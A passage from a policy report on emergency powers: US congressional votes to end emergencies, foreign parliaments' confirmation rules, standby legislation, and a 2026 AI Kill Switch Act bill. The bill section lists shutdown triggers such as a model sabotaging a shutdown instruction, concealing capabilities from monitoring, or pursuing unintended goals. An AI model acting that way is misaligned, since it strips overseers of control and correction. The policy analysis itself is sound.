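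The act has several gaps. It states that each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on each emergency every six months, but Congress treats this as optional. A Senate committee reviewed President Jimmy Carter's Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress considering whether to end any emergency between then and Miller's resolution in 2005. The act also sets no deadline if the chambers send amendments back and forth instead of appointing negotiators, and it provides no fast procedure for overriding a veto.

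Unrelated amendments can also slow a resolution down. In 2019 a resolution on the war in Yemen had a similar fast procedure under another law, but the House added a statement against anti-Semitism to it. The Senate's parliamentarian reportedly decided that the resolution had lost its privileged status because of the addition, so the Senate had to start again with its own version.

### Why the president can now veto the result

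The act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* made that impossible.

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law let either chamber of Congress cancel the suspension, and the House did. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a measure through both chambers and giving the president a chance to veto it. This reasoning also ruled out a veto by both chambers without the president.

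Congress then had to rewrite dozens of laws, including the National Emergencies Act, which it amended in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. Senator Charles Mathias, who had helped design the original act, sponsored the change. He argued that it would make little practical difference, because a president who disagreed with Congress would produce an impasse either way. That is true only if the president would have defied a concurrent resolution. If the president would have obeyed one, the amendment raised the vote Congress needed from a simple majority in each chamber to the two-thirds required to override a veto.

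### How many votes keep an emergency alive

The National Emergencies Act now uses a disapproval rule, so executive action continues unless Congress votes to end it. Under an approval rule, the action ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The table assumes that every member votes and that the president wants the emergency to continue.

| | Disapproval rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The emergency continues | The emergency lapses |
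| Votes needed to end it | 67 senators and 290 House members | 51 senators or 218 House members |
| Votes needed to keep it | 34 senators or 146 House members | 218 House members, and 51 senators or 50 and the vice president |

Under a disapproval rule, an emergency can continue with the support of just over a third of one chamber, even if everyone in the other chamber wants to end it. An approval rule lets a majority in either chamber end it by refusing consent.

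An approval rule needs an expedited procedure even more than a disapproval rule does. If senators could filibuster the approval resolution, 41 of them could end an emergency that most of Congress supported.

### Votes on the border, COVID-19 and Canada

Congress hardly used the procedure until February 2019, when President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. Congress had given him much less money for a border wall than he wanted, and the declaration let him use military funds.

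| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the House failed to override, 248–181 |
| Southern border, autumn 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override, 53–36 |
| COVID-19, 2022 | None | 48–47 in March, 62–36 in November | The House did not act |
| COVID-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President Joe Biden signed it |
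| Canada tariffs, 2025 | None | 51–48 in April, 50–46 in October | The House did not act |
| Canada tariffs, 2026 | 219–211 | None by the summer | Not law |

The first border resolution passed both chambers 20 days after its introduction, so the procedure produced quick votes. But the House was 38 votes short of overriding the veto. The Senate was seven short in an October override vote, even with 11 senators absent.

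The COVID-19 emergency is the only one Congress has ended by law. Biden first opposed the resolution but signed it on April 10, 2023, ending the emergency about a month before May 11, the date he had already planned.

The 2023 resolution also spent nearly two months in a Senate committee. The Senate apparently allows only one fast vote on each emergency in a six-month period, and it had already held one in November.

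### The year in which House days did not count

On February 1, 2025, Trump declared an emergency over fentanyl entering from Canada and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose a 25 percent tariff on Canadian goods. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, introduced a resolution to end the emergency.

In March the House adopted a special rule declaring that the coming days would not be calendar days for the purposes of the National Emergencies Act, so the committee's 15-day limit could not run out. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn’t what it seems* (2025) explained that a resolution to end an emergency could then stay in committee unless the leadership brought it up or a majority signed a petition to force it out. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) lists two more such rules, in April and September,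 which protected the emergency declaration behind Trump's worldwide tariffs.

The House can do this because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, even when a statute prescribes a procedure. Democrats had used the same power in a simpler way. In 2019 they suspended the procedure for the border emergency in the same special rule that brought their own resolution to a vote, and in 2021 they suspended it for the COVID-19 emergency.

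The Senate kept its deadline for a vote in force, and in April 2025 it voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, though Monicken reported that the resolution stood little chance in the House. A second vote in October also had no effect, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, an article posted by Sen. Tim Kaine's office.

On February 10, 2026, House leaders proposed to stop the clock again until July 31. They put the provision at the end of a rule for unrelated bills, and majority members normally support such rules. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, told the House that leaders were asking members to "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day", according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026). He and two other Republicans joined the Democrats, and the rule failed 217 to 214, The Daily Signal's *House GOP Members Revolt Against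 Trump's Tariffs* (2026) reported.

The House passed Meeks's resolution the next day, more than a year after Trump declared the emergency. Only six Republicans voted for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* argues that many others privately opposed the tariffs but saw no reason to anger the president over a resolution he would veto. The resolution went to a Senate committee on February 12, and LegiList (2026) showed no further action that summer. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which left senators with less reason to vote on it.

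Trump later imposed new tariffs on Canada under a law nearly a century old. *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026) explained that this law gives individual senators no way to force a vote. A president can therefore avoid the National Emergencies Act by choosing a different statute. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export law, not a declared emergency, so members could not have used the act to force a vote on that order either.

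### Fast votes on regulations and war

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a new federal regulation by joint resolution. After 20 days, 30 senators can petition to take the resolution out of committee. Debate lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority decides. The House has no equivalent procedure, so its leaders use special rules, as they did in 2025 for resolutions against regulations on overdrafts and payment apps (the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of S.J. Res. 18*). The act works best just after a change of president, because the new president is often glad to sign resolutions overturning a predecessor's regulations.

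The War Powers Resolution of 1973, the model for the National Emergencies Act, still lets Congress direct the president to end hostilities by concurrent resolution, although *Chadha* made the legal force of that provision doubtful. Congress responded by adding a fast procedure for a joint resolution, but only in the Senate. The Senate committee has ten days to act, no one can filibuster the motion to take up the resolution, and debate lasts at most ten hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*.

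Congress voted repeatedly on the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The Senate rejected the first resolution by 53 votes to 47 on March 4, and the House rejected another a day later, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context*. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take a joint resolution out of committee. On June 23 it voted 50 to 48 to approve a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that no such measure had passed both chambers before.

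The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Many lawyers would agree that it could not bind the president. The campaign group Demand Progress argues that it could, because Congress wrote this provision to create a binding order. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) takes a middle position, that such resolutions can have legal effects without the force of law. A court might, for example, treat one as evidence that the president was acting against Congress's will, which would put the war in Justice Jackson's lowest category.

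The majority did not last. On June 24, the day after the vote, Trump berated Republican senators in person. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted for the resolution, received a White House briefing that afternoon and voted against a nearly identical resolution that night, according to *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026).

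The House passed a second resolution in July, but the Senate rejected a similar one (Newsday, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). The Senate rejected another resolution 50–49 on September 24 (The National, *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). The House passed a third that month, 220–204. The Senate defeated it 51–48 on November 19, with three Republicans voting for it (Al Jazeera, *Senate Republicans in US reject measure to limit Trump’s war powers*, 2026).

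The War Powers Resolution also contains an approval rule: a president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the war. Congress did not authorize the war with Iran, but the administration argued that a ceasefire on April 7 had satisfied the requirement, according to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*. Courts have usually declined to settle such disputes, so the president can largely decide whether the deadline applies. An approval rule would probably work better for orders to AI developers, because a company could stop complying after the deadline and defend itself in court.

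### Bills that would end an emergency after 30 days

Members of both parties have proposed changing the National Emergencies Act so that an emergency needs Congress's approval to continue. The best-known proposal is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced in 2019. An emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and Congress would have to approve each yearly renewal. The bill would create a fast procedure for considering approval resolutions. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, has a 2026 House version, also called the *ARTICLE ONE Act*.

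Lee's bill had 18 Republican cosponsors, and a Senate committee approved it by voice vote in July 2019. But the Federation of American Scientists (2019) pointed out that the bill exempted emergencies under IEEPA, which made up all but three of the 34 then in force. Because of that exemption, the bill would not have limited the Canada emergency of 2025, and it would not limit an emergency declared under IEEPA over foreign use of an American AI model.

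Under an approval rule, Congress would probably approve many emergencies out of habit, but past votes suggest it would sometimes refuse, which critics of such rules doubt. In July 2023, the House voted on resolutions to end five old sanctions emergencies, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none got more than 30 votes. But both chambers voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and the Senate voted twice in 2025 to end the one on Canada. If members had voted the same way under an approval rule, both emergencies would have lapsed.

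They might not have voted the same way. A senator can safely vote to end an emergency when a veto is certain, and might hesitate if the vote would end it. But some of the Republicans who privately opposed the tariffs might have voted against them if their votes could have changed the outcome. The past votes are therefore only a rough guide, but they make automatic approval of a contested emergency seem unlikely.

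The more serious worry is that Congress would end a needed measure by failing to vote. The House held no votes for 54 days in the autumn of 2025. An emergency declared on the second day of that break would have lapsed more than three weeks before members returned, even if nearly all of them supported it. An accidental lapse of an AI shutdown order could be dangerous, because the developer could lawfully restart the model the next morning.

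A fast approval procedure would prevent a filibuster, but Congress would still have to be in session. The statute could require leaders to recall Congress before the deadline, and extend the deadline briefly if an attack kept members from meeting. The statute would also have to stop the president from declaring the same emergency again each month, as Hungary's government did when its authority ran out in 2021.

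An approval rule would at least make it pointless for House leaders to suspend the timetable for voting. The House can do that on its own, but under *Chadha*, extending an emergency would take a law. Leaders who wanted to protect the president would have to hold a vote and win it.

Thirty days may still be too long for AI. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have required Congress to vote on those controls. A limit of one or two weeks would have, but it would also make controls more likely to lapse by accident.

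## How do parliaments confirm emergency declarations after they are made?

Many constitutions let the government declare an emergency at once, but the declaration usually lapses unless parliament approves it within a short period. The government therefore needs a parliamentary majority to keep its emergency powers, whereas a US president can usually keep them without a vote in Congress.

Confirmation limits how long a government can use emergency powers without parliament's consent, but has little effect on what the government does before the vote. Canada's February 2022 emergency ended before the second chamber could vote on it. In December 2024, South Korea's parliament ended martial law within hours, under a rule that has no confirmation window.

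### Six countries' rules

The table covers one type of emergency in each country. Several of these countries have other types with different limits.

| Country and legal text | First window | Votes needed to continue | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | 7 days after ministers present the regulations to Parliament | Simple majority in both Houses | Regulations last at most 30 days, but ministers can make new ones |
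| France, law of April 3, 1955 | 12 days | An ordinary statute | Any length, any number of times |
| Spain, Article 116 of the constitution (state of alarm) | 15 days | Simple majority in the lower house | No limit in the text |
| South Africa, section 37 of the constitution | 21 days | Majority of all members of the National Assembly, then 60 percent for later extensions | Up to three months at a time |
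| India, Article 352 of the constitution | One month | In both houses, two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members | Six months at a time, by the same majority |
| Canada, Emergencies Act 1988 (public order emergency) | No deadline for the vote | Simple majority, and a "no" from either house ends the emergency | Up to 30 days at a time, any number of times |

Canada's *Emergencies Act* departs from the usual design. Ministers must present a motion to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days, and each house must take it up on the next sitting day. But debate has no time limit, and the emergency would run for its full 30 days even if neither house voted.

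A deadline for confirming emergency measures is only useful if parliament is there to vote. The British *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* therefore requires the Speaker to recall the Commons within five days if it has adjourned for longer. The act's section on *Parliamentary scrutiny* then gives both Houses seven days to approve the regulations. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* records that when a committee examined the bill in 2004, one member accepted the seven days but objected to repeated renewals. He expected a government with a majority to win every vote, and wanted to require a new act after the first period. Ministers have so far used other laws instead of the 2004 act, as they did for the COVID-19 lockdowns.

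France has tested its deadline for parliamentary approval more than most countries. Légifrance's *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955) allows an emergency to continue beyond 12 days only if parliament passes a statute setting a new end date. During the suburban riots of 2005, a state of emergency began on November 9 and would have ended on November 20, according to a report for the Assemblée nationale (2005). Parliament extended it for three months. After the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and the Senate by 336 to 0. Parliament passed five more extensions, and the emergency lasted almost two years.

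The first period in 2015 was short, but the extensions had no time limit. In December 2016, Lagarde, Sage and Zumkeller's *Amendement n° CL16* (2016) proposed limiting each extension to six months, but the three members did not defend it in committee. A proposal earlier that year to put the emergency rules into the constitution also included a cap, which the Sénat's comparison of the drafts lists as four months in one version and three in another. The government abandoned that revision, and the 1955 law still has no cap.

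India made its rule for confirming emergencies stricter after the emergency of 1975. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared it that June and jailed many opposition members of parliament, and both houses approved the declaration the next month. Approval then took a simple majority and let the emergency continue indefinitely. Gandhi lost the 1977 election, and the new parliament shortened the deadline for approval from two months to one, raised the required majority to two-thirds of those voting, and required a new vote every six months to continue an emergency. It also let a tenth of the lower house's members demand a special sitting to vote on ending an emergency. That last rule is worth copying because a government can control when parliament meets as well as how it votes.

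### Canada, February 2022

In late January 2022 truck drivers and others who opposed COVID-19 rules drove into Ottawa and stayed. Over the next two weeks, other groups blocked several crossings on the US border. On February 14 the government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. The next day it banned gatherings likely to lead to a breach of the peace and told banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part.

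The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) set a high threshold. An emergency had to arise from threats to the country's security and be one that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

Confirmation began quickly but did not keep up with events. The dates below come mainly from the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties* (2024).

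| Date in 2022 | Government and police | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | Cabinet declares the emergency | |
| February 16 | | Ministers present the motion in the Commons |
| February 18 | Police begin clearing central Ottawa | The Commons cancels its sitting for safety |
| February 21 | | The Commons confirms the declaration |
| February 22 | | The Senate starts its debate |
| February 23 | Cabinet revokes the declaration | The Senate withdraws the motion |
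| March 3 | | Both houses have set up the review committee |

Canada's House of Commons confirmed the emergency declaration by 185 votes to 151 (House of Commons, *Vote No. 32*, 2022). Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority and needed the New Democrats, whose leader said he would withdraw his support once the measures were no longer necessary (CTV News, *House of Commons passes Emergencies Act motion after fractious debate*). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association complained that the government had made the vote a matter of confidence (JURIST, *Canadian House of Commons approves invocation of Emergencies Act*, 2022). A government that loses a confidence vote normally resigns or calls an election, so members could not reject the emergency without risking their seats. The result is therefore weak evidence that 185 members thought the powers were needed.

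The protests had ended by the time senators began their debate, and some senators asked why the act was still in force (CTV News' *Emergencies Act committee members will take oath of secrecy*). A Senate vote against confirmation would have ended the emergency immediately. The government may have revoked the declaration sooner because it feared losing that vote, but the end of the protests was reason enough to revoke it.

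The revocation also ended two other checks. Members had filed a motion on February 21 to revoke the emergency, which the Commons would have had to take up within three sitting days. The Speaker ruled it void because there was nothing left to revoke (openparliament.ca, 2022). The joint review committee was supposed to watch the government during the emergency and could have cancelled some of its orders, but it started eight days after the emergency ended. Its main report, published in December 2024, recommended that Parliament appoint any future committee within 48 hours of a declaration.

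### The inquiry and the courts

Canada's act also requires an independent inquiry after every emergency, with a report to Parliament within 360 days. The commissioner, Judge Paul Rouleau, could see classified material and documents given to cabinet. In February 2023 he reluctantly concluded that the government had met the threshold, saying that the facts were not overwhelming and that "reasonable and informed people" could disagree (CTV News' *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*). He thought better policing would probably have made the emergency unnecessary. He also criticized the account freezes, because banks had no discretion and people who had gone home had no clear way to get their money back.

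The courts disagreed with him. In January 2024 the Federal Court held that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on January 16, 2026. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to national security existed or that ordinary laws had failed. The judges also found two breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban on gatherings criminalized peaceful protesters, and the financial order made banks disclose customer information without a warrant.

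Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that judges in common law countries have usually deferred to governments on such questions. CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government accused the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The objection has some force, since ministers in February 2022 did not know that the blockades would end within days. But the question in court was what grounds ministers had when they decided, and Parliament had made the definitions narrow to prevent a repeat of abuses under the older War Measures Act.

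The Supreme Court agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the case. Its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists filing deadlines into May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Yoon sent troops to the Assembly building and ordered them to drag lawmakers out, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025).

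Under Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, or 151 of 300, demand it. Martial law does not lapse by itself, so this is a disapproval rule, like the one in the US National Emergencies Act. Unlike in the US, the legislature has only one chamber and the president cannot veto the demand.

Members hurried to the building. Police closed the gates, reopened them to members for a while, then closed them again. JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025) describes how the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed himself climbing over the fence. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over too. Soldiers broke windows to get inside, while staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Woo insisted on following the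 normal procedure so nobody could later call the vote invalid. At about 1 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party in favor. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

The vote was possible partly because the text was short and the legal rule was simple. Members did not have to draft anything, get a committee's approval or persuade a second chamber. The opposition already controlled the Assembly, and many members were close enough to reach it at night. They could also see for themselves that there was no fighting in Seoul and that soldiers were surrounding their building, whereas Congress had to rely on the executive's account of events in the Gulf of Tonkin.

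None of this would have been enough if the soldiers had used more force. Because the threshold is based on all members, not just those present, the demand would have failed if the police and army had kept out 40 more of its supporters. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Phones and networks also kept working, so members could summon each other and the public could watch.

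The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and the court's eight justices unanimously removed him from office on April 4, 2025 (Gong, 2025, *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*). According to Asia Times, the court found that he had used troops against the National Assembly and violated basic human rights.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Confirmation is a weak check when the government has a reliable majority. Bruce Ackerman's 2004 proposal for an American emergency statute would make each renewal harder to win. The president could act alone for the first week or two, after which a simple majority of Congress could extend the powers for about two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. If the 80 percent threshold applied to each chamber, 21 senators or 88 House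 members could end an emergency by voting against an extension.

Ackerman expects the rule to influence presidents before anyone votes. A president who knows they will soon need the opposition's support has reason to consult it early and ask for less. He thinks most of the opposition would still give that support in a severe, continuing crisis.

South Africa's constitution, which he cites as a model, comes closest to his plan. It raises the required majority only once, from half of all members to 60 percent, and requires a public debate before every extension. But the country has never used the rule. For COVID-19, the government declared a "state of disaster" that lasted more than two years under the Disaster Management Act of 2002, which let a minister renew it each month without a vote in parliament. India, which has the other demanding rule in the table, also used a disaster law for its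 lockdown. A government will look for an easier route when the constitutional one is hard, so rising majorities would work only if the legislature closed off the alternatives.

Other law professors object to the plan itself. David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), attacked the power Ackerman would give the government to detain people for up to 45 days without evidence against them individually. Cole doubted that legislators would protect a small, unpopular group that bore most of the burden, and thought courts had a better record than Ackerman acknowledged. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), feared that a separate legal regime for emergencies would encourage officials to treat the ordinary constitution as suspended. Posner and Vermeule doubt that such statutes bind presidents, citing the 1970s laws on war powers and national emergencies.

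A high threshold also gives a minority bargaining power. If 21 senators could end a necessary emergency, they could demand unrelated concessions for their votes, as House Republicans did when they demanded border measures in exchange for supporting aid to Ukraine. This would hardly matter in a short crisis, because the first extension needs only a simple majority.

### What comparative research has found

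About nine in ten constitutions around the world have emergency rules. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have coded these rules by who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it, and which extra powers the government gains. In *Emergencies* (2022) they compared the rules with what happened after natural disasters. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Human rights also suffered more afterwards in countries where emergencies were easier to declare.

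They had not expected the first result, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The finding counts against the common assumption that a government needs wide discretion to save lives, but it does not show that strong emergency powers cause deaths. Countries with weak public services may also tend to have constitutions that favor the executive, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

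Written rules may also be a poor guide to practice. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino observed in *The Law of the Exception* (2004) that established democracies rarely use the emergency powers in their constitutions and prefer to pass special statutes. This fits South Africa and India during the pandemic fairly well, except that their governments already had suitable statutes. A study that codes only constitutions would miss the laws those governments used.

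### When the action is over before the vote

A parliament that refuses to confirm an emergency ends it but doesn't undo what was already done. Canada's act ends the declaration on the day of the negative vote, and Britain's expressly preserves anything officials did under regulations before they lapsed. Confirmation therefore works best on continuing measures, such as curfews, bans and detention.

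Emergency measures can end before parliament has to act, as happened in France. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the government declared an emergency there and blocked the video app TikTok. The emergency expired after 12 days without a request for an extension, and the block ended soon afterwards. Parliament never voted on either measure. In April 2025, France's highest administrative court ruled that the block had been unlawful because the government had imposed it for an indefinite period without first trying something milder.

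A legislature can still act usefully after a measure ends. Canada's senators could still have finished their debate and voted if the law had provided for a vote on whether the emergency had been justified. Neither the act's mandatory inquiry nor its system for compensating people harmed by the measures depends on the emergency still being in force. Officials who know an inquiry will review their documents may also act more carefully, though Rouleau's and the courts' findings suggest this was not enough to get the details of the Canadian orders right.

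In an AI emergency, the value of later confirmation would depend largely on whether the order could be reversed. If a government ordered a developer to switch off a model and parliament refused to confirm the order ten days later, the developer could restart the model, and the state could compensate it for the lost business. If the order was to delete every copy of the model's weights, parliament's refusal would come too late. The length of the confirmation window also matters. The 18 days of controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have outlasted the British, French and Spanish windows, but not the South African or Indian ones.

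Spain's government can declare a state of alarm by itself and seek confirmation within 15 days, but it needs the lower house's permission before declaring a "state of exception", which allows it to suspend basic rights. A law on AI emergencies could likewise let officials shut down a model and lock away its weights at once, subject to parliament's confirmation, but require a vote before anyone destroyed the weights. Someone might steal the stored copy before the vote, but a secure copy is much less dangerous than a running model. Keeping it would also leave parliament a real decision to make when it met.

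## Can emergency laws be prepared before the crisis?

Governments can prepare for an emergency by drafting a standby bill, which grants no powers until the legislature passes it. Alternatively, the legislature can enact a standing emergency power, which the executive can use as soon as a stated condition arises.

Drafting standby bills before a crisis has saved time, but legislators have usually first seen the bills during the crisis, with hours or days to object. If a law already gives officials a standing power to act, they can use it within hours, even during a recess. The main AI bills of 2026 would create standing powers. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would let the government shut down a model without a vote in Congress, but only after an incident. The shutdown order would have no end date.

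### War powers drafted in peacetime

On August 24, 1939, eight days before Germany invaded Poland, the British Parliament returned early from its summer recess and passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in one day. Officials had drafted the bill during years of planning for war, along with many of the regulations that ministers would make under it. Ministers issued the first regulations the next day.

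The act let the government make regulations for public safety, defense, public order, the conduct of a war and essential supplies. These regulations could authorize detention and the seizure of property, and could override other acts of Parliament. But the act expired after a year unless both Houses asked for an extension. The regulations also could not conscript people into the forces or industry, or have civilians tried by court-martial. The drafters had probably considered which powers Parliament would refuse, and this preparation seems to have narrowed the bill somewhat.

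Parliament lifted one of those limits after nine months. On May 22, 1940, as German troops advanced through France, it passed a law, again in a single day, that let the government require people to place themselves, their services and their property at its disposal.

The power to detain people without trial caused the most controversy. Ministers set out its details in Regulation 18B on September 1, after Parliament had voted. Members attacked the regulation in an ordinary debate on October 31, two months after the fast vote, and the government narrowed the power by requiring "reasonable cause" for each detention.

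### The flu bill and the bank plan

In October 2016, British ministers and officials rehearsed their response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Officials then drafted a pandemic influenza bill but did not publish it. The draft became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament had six days to consider that legislation, including clauses that departments had worked on for years.

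The draft suited an illness that would overwhelm hospitals, care homes and mortuaries, but it had no provision for the government to pay millions of people to stay away from work. The chancellor announced that scheme on March 20, 2020, the day after ministers introduced the bill, and they had to add the necessary power while the bill was going through Parliament. Preparation may also have made the act broader, because departments had clauses ready before anyone knew which ones the country would need. Ministers never brought the act's relaxed rules on psychiatric detention into force in England.

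The April 2008 version of the US Treasury's "Break the Glass" plan was a memo comparing options, so it was less complete than a standby bill. It mainly proposed that the Treasury buy up to $500 billion of mortgage securities through auctions, but it also considered insuring the securities, refinancing mortgages and buying shares in banks. Officials still had to write a bill in September, and the three-page bill they sent to Congress gave much less detail than the memo on how the purchases would work.

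The plan sped up the Treasury's thinking but did little to limit its powers, because the safeguards came from the bargaining in Congress. If a committee had studied the plan that spring, it could have raised the pricing problem that later led officials to buy bank shares instead. But the Treasury had a good reason for secrecy, because news that it was planning to rescue the banks might have started the panic it feared.

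### Secret drafts and published ones

Since the Eisenhower administration, American officials have kept presidential emergency action documents ready for a catastrophe, originally a nuclear attack. They include executive orders and proclamations for the president to sign, and bills to send to Congress. The government has never released any of the current documents. Records about earlier versions show that officials planned for censorship, detention of people they considered dangerous, and suspension of habeas corpus. In 2020 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed requiring presidents to disclose the documents to Congress, but his bill did not become law.

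Nobody outside the government can tell whether this preparation has narrowed the draft laws. Members of Congress would first read them after the attack, perhaps with much of Washington destroyed.

Britain drafted emergency legislation in advance in 2011. The limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge had fallen from 28 days to 14, and in February the government published two short draft bills to restore the 28 days for three months in an emergency. A committee of both Houses examined them that spring and found that Parliament would struggle to debate them when they were needed, however they were worded. Members could hardly discuss whether the police needed more time without discussing the suspects already in custody, which might prejudice their trials. Parliament also could not pass a bill while it was dissolved for an election. The committee preferred a standing power for ministers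 to extend the limit by order.

Public examination of a standby bill can show whether it would work and whether it goes too far. When executives have prepared emergency legislation alone, the main benefit has mostly been speed.

### The power over the electric grid

Congress created a fairly well-designed standing power in December 2015, when it added section 215A to the Federal Power Act. It covers cyberattacks and physical attacks on the electric grid, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. The emergency can have already begun or be in "imminent danger" of occurring, but it must threaten significant harm to the reliability of critical parts of the grid.

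The president first identifies the emergency in writing and promptly notifies the relevant committees of Congress. The energy secretary can then order grid companies, without notice or a hearing, to take whatever measures the secretary judges necessary. Each order expires within 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 more days at a time, but only if the president states in writing each time that the emergency or the need for the measure continues. Federal regulators must let companies recover the costs they prudently incurred in complying.

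Congress never has to vote, so a determined president could keep an order going indefinitely. The short limit still means that someone has to reconsider the order every two weeks, and it lapses if no one renews it. An AI attack on the grid could meet the trigger, though the section requires a "malicious act", and lawyers might argue about whether a model acting on its own had committed one. Officials could perhaps tell a utility to disconnect a data center if that would protect the grid, but they could not use the section to stop a model that was harming hospitals or banks.

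### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company behind the system must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill may therefore exclude models that developers use only internally, or that they publish for others to run but don't host themselves.

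The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

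Only the second of the four requires harm. But all four must already have happened, so a credible warning that a model was about to cause its first incident would not be enough.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. A shopping assistant that kept ordering the wrong groceries would arguably meet it by pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so officials would struggle to justify a full shutdown in such a case.

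Before acting, the secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide the case.

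Congress would receive a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The order would not expire, and neither chamber would have to confirm it, so the secretary could leave a model switched off for years if no court intervened.

The power would probably be available as soon as the bill became law. The bill includes initial definitions of the companies and systems covered, which the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to update. The duty to build a shutdown capability would have to wait for a rule, also due within 90 days. In the first months, the government might therefore order a shutdown that a company had not yet prepared to carry out.

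### Whether the bill fits the incidents of 2026

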